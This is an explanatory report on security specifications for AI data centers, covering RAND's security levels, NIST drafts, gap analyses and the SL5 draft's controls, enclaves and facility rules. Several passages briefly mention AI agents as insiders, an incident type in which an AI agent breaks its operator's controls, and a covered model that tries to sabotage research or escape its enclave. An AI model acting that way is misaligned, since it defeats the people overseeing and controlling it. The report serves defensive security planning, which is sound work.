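# Security specifications for AI hardware, supply chains and networks against sophisticated attackers

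## What a security specification for AI infrastructure is and what it protects

A security specification for AI infrastructure is a written set of requirements for protecting the computers, networks and buildings that organizations use to train and run AI models. The requirements are precise enough for an assessor to determine whether a facility or product meets them. The attackers range from lone hackers to the intelligence services of large states, and they may want to copy a model or the data behind it, or to damage the model. Industrial control systems and cryptographic devices have had their own specifications for years, but AI data centers have not. As late as July 2026, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reported a lack of established standards, guidelines and best practices for securing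 AI data centers. The draft analyzes threats and suggests remedies but does not yet set requirements.

### A model's path through the data center

The most valuable things to steal in such a facility are the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. They are stored in a set of files, and anyone who copies those files can run the model. Guo and Tomlinson divide the data center's computing environment into four zones (storage, computing, access and management), all of which help get a model from the disk to its users.

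The weights start in the storage zone, next to the training data. Operators often keep bulk data in object storage, which stores and retrieves each item by a unique ID. Faster disks and file systems hold the data the machines will need soon. Data from outside reaches this storage through the access zone, the part of the data center that faces external networks. Servers there called data transfer nodes move large datasets at high speed, bringing in training data, and can also send data out. A high-security facility can cap the rate of traffic in and out.

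To run the model, servers in the computing zone load the weights into the memory of accelerators, the chips (such as GPUs) that do the heavy computation. That memory sits in the same package as the chip, because a language model often has to reread its weights for each word fragment it produces. Disk encryption no longer protects the weights at this point, because the chip can only compute with unencrypted weights.

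A large model runs on many accelerators at once. Short links such as Nvidia's NVLink connect the accelerators within a rack, and a fast network such as InfiniBand connects the racks. To save time, machines on these networks read and write one another's memory directly, largely bypassing the operating system. Training adds to the traffic because the accelerators keep exchanging gradients, the corrections to the model's weights that each computes from its share of the data. Some developers now spread one training run over several sites. Microsoft connects its sites with dedicated fiber-optic cables, so part of its internal network lies outside any site's perimeter.

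Users of a hosted model never handle the weights. Their requests go to the AI gateway in the access zone, which passes each one to a suitable server and returns the answer. An operator can also use the gateway to log requests, limit their number and filter the answers. In a distillation attack, an attacker sends a great many queries through the gateway and trains a cheaper model on the answers to imitate the original, without accessing any protected files.

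Administrators work from the management zone, where they schedule jobs, set up machines and watch for intrusions. They reach each server through its management controller, a small separate computer on the server board. The controller lets them restart the machine remotely, change its startup settings and replace its firmware, the low-level software that starts and controls the hardware. It works independently of the server's operating system and usually has its own network. An intruder who takes over the controller therefore operates below most of the machine's security software, and code hidden in firmware can survive wiping the disk and reinstalling the operating system.

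Guo and Tomlinson leave the site perimeter, the building, power and cooling, the supply chain and the staff to a companion initiative. A specification for a whole facility must cover them, because a bribed technician or a tampered server can get around even the best network defenses.

### What there is to steal or spoil

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US research nonprofit RAND, focuses on the weights alone for two reasons. First, the weights are the product of all the data, research and computing that went into the model. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a stolen model cost less than half a cent per thousand word fragments at the time. The second reason is practical. A leading model's weights fill terabytes, so an unusual transfer might be noticed, and most people who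 work with a model never need to read the whole file.

Saved training states are a less obvious target. In very large clusters, hardware fails daily and sometimes hourly, and Guo and Tomlinson warn that one failed machine can halt a run of several weeks. Developers therefore save the state of the run at intervals so they can resume from the last good point. Each saved state contains the weights at that moment, so a long run leaves a series of nearly finished models in storage. RAND counts extra, less well guarded copies of sensitive data among the standard routes of attack.

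A specification also protects algorithms and data. The algorithms are the methods a developer uses to get more out of the same chips and data. The data includes customers' prompts and documents, as well as training sets that are expensive to collect. Attackers may want to steal this data or tamper with it, since poisoned training data can skew the resulting model.

A training run can also lose its integrity in other ways. Guo and Tomlinson point to research on Rowhammer-style attacks, which disturb memory cells until stored values flip. On GPUs, such attacks have substantially lowered the accuracy of models. Results can also be corrupted without an attacker, because some defective processors pass factory tests and then return wrong answers to ordinary arithmetic without an error message. An operator who finds damaged weights therefore has to rule out a bad chip before suspecting a foreign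 intelligence service.

RAND's 2024 framework covers only the theft, copying or mimicry of model weights. RAND set integrity and availability aside as important but separate concerns, so a facility could meet a high RAND level and still have no tested defense against sabotage.

### From a general control to an assessor's check

A specification is made up of controls, each of which is a single requirement. The main American collection is NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, known as SP 800-53, which groups controls into families such as access control, configuration management and supply chain risk management. One control that suits model weights well is AC-3(2), reprinted in full in myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization*. It requires an organization to "enforce dual authorization for" certain commands or actions, meaning that two people must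 approve them, and leaves a blank for the organization to list which ones. NIST says the control reduces the risk from insiders. It adds that organizations should consider rotating the duty to guard against collusion, and should weigh the danger of delay where safety calls for an immediate response.

Nobody can assess a dual-authorization control until someone specifies which actions need two people's approval. Specialists call this blank in the control a parameter. Without it, a company could require two signatures for changes to the payroll system and none for copying its best model, and still have a dual-authorization rule. For an AI data center, the parameter might be "any command that copies, exports or decrypts model weights."

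If each operator fills in a control's blanks, two facilities can meet the same control and have little in common. FedRAMP, the US program that approves cloud services for federal agencies, removes much of that freedom. For example, another control in the catalog forbids certain software to run with higher privileges than the person using it, and NIST leaves the list of software open. FedRAMP's *Access Control* sets the list to "any software except software explicitly documented", so a provider has to justify each exception in writing.

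To check whether a system meets its specification, assessors can use SP 800-53A, a companion volume from NIST (2022). Notes on the guide, titled *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems*, list three methods: examine, interview and test. For the two-person rule, an assessor could read the procedure that names the approvers, then ask the administrators what they do when the second approver is unavailable. The most informative step would be to try copying a dummy weight file with only one approval and see whether the system refuses. Not every assessor will do this. NIST's procedures for a related set of requirements allow independent, third-party and government-sponsored assessments with varying degrees of rigor, so a pass can rest on a reading of documents or on weeks of attempted break-ins.

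An overlay adapts a catalog to a particular setting by adding, removing or tightening controls. NIST has already written one for high-performance computing, which covers the supercomputers used in scientific laboratories. The architecture of those machines shaped today's AI data centers. Guo and Tomlinson intend to draw on that overlay when NIST writes guidelines for AI. An AI overlay could, for example, keep the dual-authorization control and fill in its blank the same way for every organization.

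Guidance is advice. A standard is a document that a recognized body issues for common use, and it may be loose or exact. A specification is exact by definition, but anyone can write one, including a company for its own suppliers. Law binds people whether or not they agree to it. The same text can move from one status to another, so what one company reads as advice may be a contractual duty for its competitor. Private organizations may use the NIST publications voluntarily, and NIST's standards do not apply to national security systems unless the officials in charge of those systems approve. Yet the U.S. Department of Education's *Access Control Standard* (2023) requires the department's employees, contractors and outside service providers to comply with access controls that follow the order of SP 800-53. NIST wrote a further set of requirements for agencies to put into contracts with outside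 organizations that hold sensitive but unclassified government information. Canada's government adopted the assessment procedures for that set for use in its own contracts, according to the Cyber Centre's *Assessing security requirements for specified information*.

### RAND's five attackers and five levels

The writer of a security specification must decide which attackers justify measures such as two-person approval, which slows work down, or shielding a building against radio leakage, which is far more expensive. The field now uses a scale from RAND, which defined five classes of attacker by their resources and matched each with a Security Level (SL), the protection that should stop that class. The SL5 draft, a later attempt at a full specification, is named after the highest level. The table gives the definitions as *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues,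 2026) restates them.

| Level | Attacker to be stopped | People | Time | Budget for the operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates; insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state services, standard operations | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million |
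| SL5 | The most capable states, top-priority operations | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion |

Insiders are an awkward fit for SL3, which also covers crime syndicates. A disgruntled senior researcher has far fewer resources than a syndicate but already has access that the syndicate would have to gain. RAND grouped the two because it judged that sound defenses against them would cost about the same.

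The most capable class of attacker RAND considers has about 1,000 specialists in hacking, human espionage and physical operations, who can work for years on one target. Their budget is up to $1 billion, a hundred times that of the class below. They can also draw on infrastructure and access that a state has built up over decades, legal protection at home, and the ability to intercept communications. RAND has in mind only the handful of operations that the most capable states give top priority, whereas the leading cyber powers can each mount more than 100 SL4-type operations a year.

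For each level, RAND listed the measures it considered a minimum, and each list includes all the earlier ones. SL3 introduces a requirement that several people approve sensitive access to weights. SL4 adds hardware limits on how fast data can leave the weight store, and confidential computing, which uses hardware isolation and encrypted memory to hide data in use from the machine's operator. SL5 calls for a completely isolated network around the stored weights. The number of independent security layers rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Some entries are easy to assess because RAND borrowed them from existing regimes, such as FedRAMP's "High" standard at SL4. Others, like "increased" guarding, give an assessor nothing to measure. RAND did not offer the lists as a complete standard, and they are better read as a benchmark for people who write specifications.

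### How RAND judged what attackers can do

Underneath the levels lies a catalog of 38 attack vectors, or distinct ways to get closer to the weights. RAND sorted them into nine categories:

- running unauthorized code
- compromising existing credentials
- undermining the access control system
- bypassing the main security system
- attacks specific to AI
- gaining difficult access to data or networks, for instance across an air gap (the absence of any link to outside networks) or through emanations, the signals that leak from equipment
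- physical intrusion
- supply chain attacks
- human intelligence, such as bribery, extortion or the planting of a job candidate

RAND included an attack vector in its catalog if it found evidence of real-world use, if most of the experts who commented thought the vector was new but likely, or if several experts testified to uses that never became public.

RAND interviewed 32 experts according to its methods chapter, or 31 according to its conclusion. Fourteen held senior posts at leading AI companies, and six were government national security staff. They scored how feasible each vector was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). They then reviewed the provisional scores, objected where they disagreed, and in some cases debated them in workshops. Most commented on only a minority of the vectors. Because some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, RAND describes the published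 score as a conceptual "center of mass" of opinion rather than an average. It overruled an expert only where known cases contradicted the expert's view. RAND then assigned a measure against a given vector to the lowest security level whose attacker scored above 1. Eight vectors were scored as likely infeasible for the three weaker classes of attacker and feasible for at least one of the two stronger ones. These vectors account for some of what SL4 and SL5 require beyond ordinary good practice.

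The levels rest on expert judgment, not on measured break-in rates. To produce the scores, RAND asked how likely one operation was to succeed against an average technology company with SL1 protection, adding a specific defense only where the vector was an attack on that defense. The scores show which attacks to worry about, but not how much any control reduces an attack's chance of success. For that, RAND relied on further rounds of consultation.

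RAND had good reason to work this way, because many of the national security experts it consulted said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A count of known incidents would therefore understate the worst attackers. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the upper levels, where the evidence was thinnest. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against everyone, and others thought that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND reflects this disagreement in its wording, saying that a system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attacker, while one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to". In 2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve at the time. Anyone who certifies a facility at the upper levels is certifying that it matches a contested professional opinion, which is still useful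 because the alternative is for each company to form its own opinion in private.

### Know-how that leaks in conversation

In 2026 RAND extended the framework to algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. These insights are valuable because their gains compound. From 2012 to 2023, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. Stolen weights give a thief one model that works immediately, but a stolen training method can improve every model he later builds, provided he has the chips, data and engineers to use it.

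Defenses that work for model weights are poorly suited to protecting know-how. Terabytes of weights are slow to move and can stay on a few guarded servers, while an insight may fit into a few sentences and be found in code, slides, chat messages and people's heads. Workshop participants observed that an idea as important as the attention mechanism, the core of the transformer design behind modern language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 attack vectors, six of them new. Most of the new ones involve people or plain observation: former employees, skilled questioning, surveillance from outside and inside the building, and looking over someone's shoulder. The experts thought even amateurs could use several of the older ones, including exposed passwords and misconfigured systems.

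The evidence is similar in kind to that of 2024 but somewhat thinner. Twenty experts took part, ten of them in person, and the team converted yes-or-no ratings into the five-point scale. The experts agreed on the central remedy, dividing knowledge into compartments so that no one insider holds all of it. They disagreed about physical measures such as soundproofed rooms and shielding against emanations. Most with an intelligence background thought these essential against states, while some from conventional cybersecurity doubted they were worth the cost.

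The measures at the top level include travel restrictions for researchers, a ban on remote work on the protected insights, and on-site living quarters. Few developers will want to apply these to everything they know. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore keep separate scales for weights and insights, and they expect that a developer might reasonably hold its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2. A claim to have reached "SL4" means little unless the developer says whether it applies to weights or insights.

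## The case for extending existing standards first

Much of an AI data center's security depends on routine work, such as canceling the accounts of people who leave, installing security updates, checking visitors at the door and reading the logs. SP 800-53 already contains controls for all of this, and companies have years of practice in meeting them. Supporters of extending existing standards would keep these controls, add the ones that AI facilities need, and raise the requirements in phases. When NIST (2025) collected comments for a workshop on AI cybersecurity, commenters asked for much the same approach and told it not to recreate what already exists.

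Audits take less time when assessors and companies already know the standard. An assessor who has checked many systems against SP 800-53 knows what good evidence for a control looks like, and a cloud company with FedRAMP approval has much of that evidence on file. The first assessors to use an entirely new specification would have to work out what each requirement means, and they could easily disagree. Industry bodies are already adapting their audit instructions to AI. The Cloud Security Alliance, which publishes a catalog of controls for cloud services, has issued guidelines for auditing model providers. Auditors following them verify, for example, that audits cover a model's training, validation, deployment and updates, and that the provider can trace past changes to the model.

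A baseline can also become binding without a new law. Federal contracts and FedRAMP already require contractors and cloud providers to implement controls from SP 800-53, and a government buyer could require a baseline for AI data centers in the same way. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan calls for new technical standards for high-security AI data centers, and *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley, describes Guo and Tomlinson's draft as carrying out that call.

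NIST lists foreign intelligence entities among the threats that the SP 800-53 catalog addresses. Most organizations, however, start from one of three baselines in a companion volume, SP 800-53B. NIST selected the controls in each baseline according to whether a breach would do low, moderate or high harm. None of the three includes the two-person rule, AC-3(2), or the control against information leaking through electromagnetic emanations, PE-19. The writers of an AI overlay could add both just by citing them and filling in any parameters that NIST leaves open.

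Even the SL5 draft, which is meant to defend against the strongest states, is an overlay on SP 800-53. According to an account on the website of MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, the draft uses this format because high-security organizations already rely on SP 800-53 and can easily adopt an overlay, and because an overlay shows clearly what is new. The dispute is therefore much more about how strong the first version has to be than about its form.

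### What existing standards miss in a training cluster

How far extension can go depends on how much of the old material still works. The most direct attempt to find out is the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a gap analysis from a Washington think tank. The standards it surveys include:

- NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, which describes the outcomes a security program should achieve
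- SP 800-53, and SP 800-171, the shorter set for outside organizations that hold sensitive government information
- NIST's AI Risk Management Framework
- ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security
- SOC 2, a type of auditor's report on a service provider's controls
- the Cloud Security Alliance's control catalogs

To keep the task manageable, the foundation considered only data centers that train the most advanced models and have a single owner and a single user. Shared facilities and those that serve models to the public raise further problems, which it left for later work. Its main finding is that the common standards were not designed for AI training, though it regards many of their control families as still applicable. Developers now have to either treat a training cluster like any other data center or invent their own controls, which outsiders have no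 consistent basis for judging.

One of the six gaps the foundation found concerns the direction of traffic. In an ordinary data center, security staff worry most about north-south traffic, which passes between the internal network and the outside. The operator can put a firewall or an inspection device on that path, and can divide the internal network into segments with barriers between them. In a training cluster, the great majority of traffic is east-west, from one internal machine to another. The accelerators have to keep combining the gradients they compute, and Guo and Tomlinson note that these exchanges cause sudden bursts and congestion on networks that may link tens of thousands of accelerators. Stopping to inspect each packet would delay the whole training run. In many places there is also nowhere to put an inspection device, because the accelerators in a rack communicate over their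 own links and direct memory access largely bypasses the operating system, where security software normally runs.

An intruder who controls one server in the cluster may be able to pull data from others without attracting attention, since the machines routinely exchange large blocks of weights. The perimeter still has some value against theft, because a thief must eventually get terabytes out of the building, and a cap on outgoing traffic can slow him down or expose him. The cap does not stop a saboteur, who can spoil a training run without sending anything out.

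The management network is another gap, because an intruder who gets into it can spread across the cluster. The foundation recommends treating it as a "Tier-0" network, the class that operators reserve for systems that control all the others. Firmware is also a gap. Accelerators, network cards and switches all run firmware that the operator has to trust, and buyers have little leverage to demand changes because so few companies sell AI hardware. The foundation wants operators to vet firmware suppliers.

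Existing standards also give too little protection to saved training states, or checkpoints. The foundation wants operators to guard checkpoint storage as strictly as their most privileged systems. It also found that, outside classified facilities, data center standards rarely recommend adequate protection against emanations.

The remaining gap is in detection and response. Monitoring tools made for office networks may not keep up with a cluster's traffic. If they do raise an alarm, isolating the suspect machines can be expensive because it can idle many accelerators. The foundation asks for an agreed list of AI incidents, such as weight theft and checkpoint poisoning, with a response plan for each. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the US civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA), supplies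 a small part of this. It sets out ten voluntary practices and ties them to the Cybersecurity Framework, which shows how an agency can extend an old document to a new problem. But the type of incident it defines, in which an AI agent breaks its operator's controls without instruction from the operator or an attacker, does not include weight theft by a foreign intelligence service.

The foundation compared documents with the architecture of a training cluster, so its analysis shows where controls fit badly but provides little evidence of how often attackers exploit the mismatch. It recommends that writers start with the high baseline in SP 800-53B, review it for accelerator and management networks, and record where a control must be reinterpreted or replaced with one that achieves the same purpose. For example, an overlay might replace inspection between network segments with a requirement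 that every machine prove its identity before joining the cluster.

### NIST's comparison with supercomputers

In SP 800-239, a July 2026 NIST draft, Guo and Tomlinson came to a similar view from a different starting point. The supercomputing community had welcomed NIST's overlay for supercomputers, so Guo and Tomlinson asked how an AI data center differs from a supercomputing facility. Both have the same four zones and run huge parallel jobs over fast networks. Some of the differences they list, such as the lower numerical precision of AI chips, have no obvious bearing on security, but others clearly do.

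The access zone has changed most. An AI data center may take requests from the public, fetch outside documents while composing an answer, and exchange data with other systems on behalf of AI agents. Each of these gives attackers a path that scientific supercomputers mostly lack. Supercomputing centers commonly schedule jobs with a program called SLURM, while AI operators increasingly use Kubernetes, which runs software in isolated packages called containers. Containers make it easier for many customers to share machines, but an attacker who breaks out of one may reach the underlying server or another customer's memory. An accelerator that does not clear its memory after a job may also leave data behind for the next customer to read.

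Sharing also creates what Guo and Tomlinson call a three-way "Trust Dilemma." Customers want to keep their data private, model owners want to protect their weights, and the operator has to guard the facility against malicious code from either. The draft adds AI agents to the list of insiders because they act with some autonomy inside the systems they serve.

One of the listed threats weakens the argument that audits against existing standards are already familiar. Auditors traditionally examine a system at one moment, but the models, data and software in an AI data center keep changing. Guo and Tomlinson want automatic logging wherever anyone touches the data, and custody records that follow the data from its arrival to its influence on the weights. An assessor trained on SP 800-53 would know the controls but might need new tools and habits to check them.

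The draft recommends that operators log queries and answers at the gateway and screen prompts before they reach the model. Operators should also watch for unusual patterns in who uses which data and models, and in how processes communicate with one another. Inside the facility, the draft recommends zero trust, which means operators assume an attacker has already broken in and check that every user, device and program is authorized for each request it makes. It also recommends two hardware measures, confidential computing and a root of trust. The root of trust is a component that verifies software before it runs, and the device's other security checks depend on it.

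People should give final approval to critical actions, such as releasing a model for general use. For failures during training, Guo and Tomlinson suggest recomputing only the lost part of a step instead of returning to the last checkpoint. They would also build automatic compliance checks into the facility from the earliest design stage, so that customers and hardware exporters could see the results continuously.

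These proposals match the foundation's six gaps unevenly.

| Gap in existing standards | What Guo and Tomlinson propose |
|---|---|
| Traffic inside the cluster | Zero trust; monitoring of communication patterns |
| Management network | More monitoring, but no remedy specific to management controllers |
| Hardware, firmware and suppliers | A root of trust to check firmware; the supply chain is out of scope |
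| Checkpoints | Better recovery from failures, but nothing specific on guarding the saved copies |
| Detection and response | Continuous logging and faster recovery |
| Physical security and emanations | Out of scope |

The companion initiative for everything outside the computing environment matters as much as the draft itself, because an attacker who shuts down the cooling can stop a cluster whose computing environment meets every guideline. In September 2026, NIST released a draft revision of its general guide for such systems, the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2026), which deals with computers that control physical equipment and now covers building automation. NIST's announcement does not connect the guide to AI data centers, so an operator would have to work out how to apply it there.

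### A first phase and what might follow

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, has made the clearest case for phasing in a security standard. Its report *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by Erich Grunewald and Asher Brass Gershovich, proposes a standard that starts with current best practice and later advances to levels that can withstand attacks by sophisticated states. The report draws on interviews and other input from 21 experts in cyber and hardware security.

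The argument for a standard is partly economic. A company that loses its model weights does not pay for the harm to national security or to other firms, so it will tend to spend too little on prevention. A standard would let governments set a minimum level of security through their purchasing and export rules. Export rules matter because energy and permitting constraints will push many new facilities outside the West, where IAPS expects them to be especially vulnerable. A company that met the standard could also prove this to investors, insurers and customers, who now have little evidence of how secure a company is.

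Phasing in the requirements also makes sense because some of the defenses do not exist yet. IAPS judges that today's AI hardware is probably poorly defended against side-channel attacks, in which an attacker measures a chip's power use or radio emissions to infer secrets such as encryption keys. Outside researchers struggle to study the problem because the chip designs are secret. Grunewald and Brass Gershovich therefore want governments to fund research on such defenses while the standard is being developed. Until that research produces usable defenses, operators would not know how to meet a requirement to resist side-channel attacks, and assessors would not know how to test for it.

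The agenda for NIST's *Securing AI Data Center* (2026), a virtual workshop held in July, lists talks on two possible foundations for a first phase. One is "RAND SL3 Standard", by Jair Aguirre of RAND. The other is "AI Data Center Security Standard Framework", by Guo's coauthor Bennett Tomlinson, who works at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI, which the government has since renamed, is the part of NIST that deals with AI companies. The agenda gives only titles, and neither RAND nor CAISI appears to have published the document behind its talk, so outsiders cannot yet tell which controls either document contains.

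Under RAND's 2024 levels, an SL3 standard would be meant to stop insiders and crime syndicates. But to be useful, it would have to turn the vaguer entries on RAND's list into requirements an assessor can test.

Extending existing standards might not require much beyond what leading companies already claim to do. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay in a security newsletter, puts the leading AI companies at roughly SL3 today. It also describes a reported breach at Anthropic in April 2026, when an unauthorized group used a contractor's access to reach the company's restricted Mythos Preview model on the day of its limited release. The group used the model, and the essay does not describe a theft of its weights, but SL3 is also supposed to control what trusted outsiders can do. The essay's estimate is of little use until someone independent can check it, which is a good argument for introducing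 a modest standard soon.

NIST is also extending its existing documents to AI systems, though at the level of software and models. Its Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) project, as announced, has overlays for generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers, but none for data centers. The developers' overlay comes closest to protecting weights, because NIST plans to match controls in SP 800-53 to the security-critical parts of a model.

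The only content so far is an annotated outline of the predictive AI overlay from January 2026. NIST (2026) assumes there that an organization already meets the moderate baseline, while the foundation's proposal starts from the high baseline, one step up. In October 2026 NIST renamed the project *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, after an executive order told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

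NIST's *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025) is even looser. It arranges advice on AI under the outcomes of the Cybersecurity Framework, which helps a company set priorities but gives an assessor no exact requirement to check. NIST expected to issue the next version in the summer of 2026, according to Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026). NIST still listed the profile as a draft in August, when Megas, Patrick and Snyder (2026) published their *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop #1*.

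### Whether a baseline would become the ceiling

Some engineers object to starting from a catalog. In *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, Comer and Young (2026) apply System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method from safety engineering, to an AI data center under attack by a state. They begin with the losses the owner cannot accept and use these to guide the design. In their view, a team that starts from threats and technical controls ends up assessing design choices that someone has already made. They list connectivity, the flow of materials and the presence of people among the trade-offs between a facility's mission and its protection. A catalog offers many controls on who may enter a server hall, but a team that starts from losses might first ask how often anyone needs to enter, and then design the hall to need fewer visits. Designers can combine the two methods by recording their conclusions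 as controls from SP 800-53, but only if they do the analysis before the facility is built.

The main objection to phases also concerns construction. A baseline against criminals may be all that operators ever meet. Once a government buyer accepts it, an operator who goes further spends more and wins no extra contracts, so a company that already spends too little on security has little reason to exceed it. Meanwhile, IAPS reports that companies plan to invest hundreds of billions of dollars a year, mostly in AI data centers, and that these facilities are not on track to be secure against advanced states. It also warns that building security in from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later, and sometimes the only way. An operator can change a password rule in an afternoon, but it is much harder to shield a finished hall against emanations or replace thousands of servers from a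 supplier that turns out to be unsafe. As early as 2024, RAND said that sufficient security might require investments "starting today" and well beyond the default path.

Supporters of phases can reply that the first version of a standard could give dates for the later ones, so that no phase comes as a surprise. A government contract could then require the operator to meet each version in turn or lose the business. Requirements that an operator cannot add later could move into the first phase, even if they are meant to stop attackers that belong to a later one. The first phase would then apply SL3 rules to accounts and software, and stricter rules to walls, cable routes and hardware purchases.

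This answers the objection in principle, but it works only if operators know the long-term physical requirements before they build. The current work is proceeding in nearly the opposite order. NIST has begun with the computing environment, much of which operators can change later, and has left the building and the supply chain to an initiative that has yet to produce a comparable draft. NIST had also aimed to publish the first COSAiS overlay for comment in early fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025, but the project page still shows nothing beyond the January outline. A phased standard could protect the facilities now under construction if a short list of building and procurement requirements came out first.

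## The case for writing specifications against the strongest states now

A phased standard needs an early list of requirements for buildings and hardware, and the SL5 draft is the nearest thing to one. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) limited the first version of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* to measures that operators must plan years ahead, such as building secure halls, ordering suitable chips and setting up a program to vet staff. They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit effort that began in March 2025. About 100 people work on the task force's technical side, including security engineers from leading AI companies, government specialists and data center operators.

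The task force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to, but does not ask them to operate at that level today. Its members call this "optionality", meaning that a company does the slow work in advance and puts off the decision. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, an earlier outline of the project, allowed three to six months for the switch. The organizers also thought that, on the default path, companies would probably automate AI research before any of them reached SL5.

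### Why supporters do not want to wait

The argument depends on timing. A model's value to a foreign state can jump within months, when a new version turns out to do something its predecessor could not, but buildings and chips take much longer to change. Chip designers have to settle security features before they send a design to the factory, so a customer who asks later must wait for another generation of chips. A company that waits until the threat is obvious may be unable to get protection in time, however much it spends.

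Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a company that is close to automating AI research. Anyone who stole a model at that stage would gain a workforce of researchers. In a conference talk, *Security*, Thiergart (2025) also answered the objection that protecting American models is pointless if China catches up anyway. She argued that two countries have more reason to sabotage each other when they are nearly level, and that a developer that loses a few weeks at the critical point might never recover, though she conceded that nobody knows how long a recovery would take. The draft therefore goes further than RAND's 2024 framework, which dealt only with theft. It aims to protect the secrecy, integrity and availability of models and research software, and of the models' inputs and outputs.

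TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a report which concluded that neither existing data centers nor AI companies could keep a capable state from stealing weights. According to the report, China would also delay exports of generators, transformers and other parts if it thought the United States was close to superintelligence. If that is right, waiting times for these parts could lengthen just when a company needs them.

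Nevo, the first author of RAND's 2024 report on model weights, makes the same case for optionality in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* but gives the US government the leading role. In the proposed "sprint", the White House would coordinate the defense, energy, commerce and intelligence agencies for two to three years. The NSA would help companies audit their code, and agencies would share anti-tamper technology, including some that the government has so far declined to share. The Defense or Energy Department would first build small pilot sites that run models but do not train them. These sites could also take in a model whose importance becomes clear only after training. The department would later build full-scale centers costing tens of billions of dollars, which the government would own and run with private partners, as it does the Energy Department's national laboratories.

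Like IAPS, Nevo expects companies to spend too little on security on their own, and adds that a company falls behind its competitors if it pays for strong security and they do not. As evidence, Nevo cites Google DeepMind's published plan, which at the time called for only SL2 for models that substantially raise the ability to cause a mass-casualty event.

Supporters disagree about how long the work will take. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI companies could reach SL3 in about a year and SL4 in two to three years with private money, and that SL5 would take at least five years with active support from national security agencies. Counting from the paper's publication in July 2026, SL5 would arrive in mid-2031 at the earliest, about two years after the task force's target. If the longer estimate is right, the case for starting now is stronger,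 but companies should not plan on SL5 being available by 2029.

Nevo is a senior author of the Gekker paper, and Thiergart and colleagues thank Gekker for contributing to the SL5 draft. The agreement among these three documents that the need is urgent is therefore weaker evidence than it would be from three independent groups.

### How the SL5 draft works

The draft reprints NIST's text for each control it takes from SP 800-53, fills in some of the blanks and adds guidance for AI. The latest web edition, the SL5 Task Force's *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), dates from June. It is still a first version, with 43 controls in ten families. A site that met all 43 would not yet be at SL5, because the draft leaves out most ordinary controls. The complete overlay will build on Impact Level 6, the Defense Department's requirements for cloud systems that hold secret information.

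The draft adds more to some controls than to others. For the two-person rule, AC-3(2), Thiergart and colleagues let each company choose which actions to cover, so two companies could still choose differently. They ask only that the company emphasize actions involving the most sensitive models or their encryption keys. But the draft requires one of the two approvers for any operation on weights to hold the highest staff level. The company must also enforce the rule technically, for example by splitting a key so that neither person can use it alone.

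The network has two layers. The outer layer, called the SL5 Network, has no connection to any outside network. Staff use it to develop and train models and to run them internally. The inner layer consists of weight enclaves, the only places where a "covered model" may run. Each company sets the capability threshold at which a model becomes covered. Training or fine-tuning a covered model, answering queries with it and studying its inner workings all require direct access to its weights, so they take place in an enclave. Less risky models may run in the outer layer.

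Machines in an enclave must run only software on an approved list, and staff must test and cryptographically sign all code before moving it in. The draft also bans interactive coding environments, in which a researcher types a few lines and sees the result at once. A researcher studying the internals of a covered model would have to have each new experiment tested and signed before running it, so work that now takes a few minutes could take much longer.

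The outer layer has looser rules so that research can continue. Suppose a covered model designs an experiment and writes the code for it. The model runs in the enclave, but its code goes to a confined, low-privilege machine in the outer layer. Faulty or malicious code therefore never runs on a machine that holds the weights. This separation also offers some protection against a covered model that tries to sabotage research or escape, although the draft has no measures specifically for that threat yet.

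An enclave must stay within one building, and no network may link two enclaves directly. Hardware limits how fast data can leave, and transfers too large for that limit must travel on encrypted disks.

### Building to the rules for secret facilities

Only one section of the draft, on buildings, has no equivalent in SP 800-53. It draws on Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705), which since 2010 has governed sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs), the rooms where US agencies handle their most closely held intelligence. The SL5 version replaces classified information with protected models and secrets.

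Any machine with a network path to protected information must be in a red zone, a hardened area built to the SCIF rules. A black zone has no such path, though it may be in the same building. Every workstation on the SL5 Network must be in a red zone, so the rules apply well beyond the server hall. A company with researchers in San Francisco and servers in another state needs a red zone in San Francisco too.

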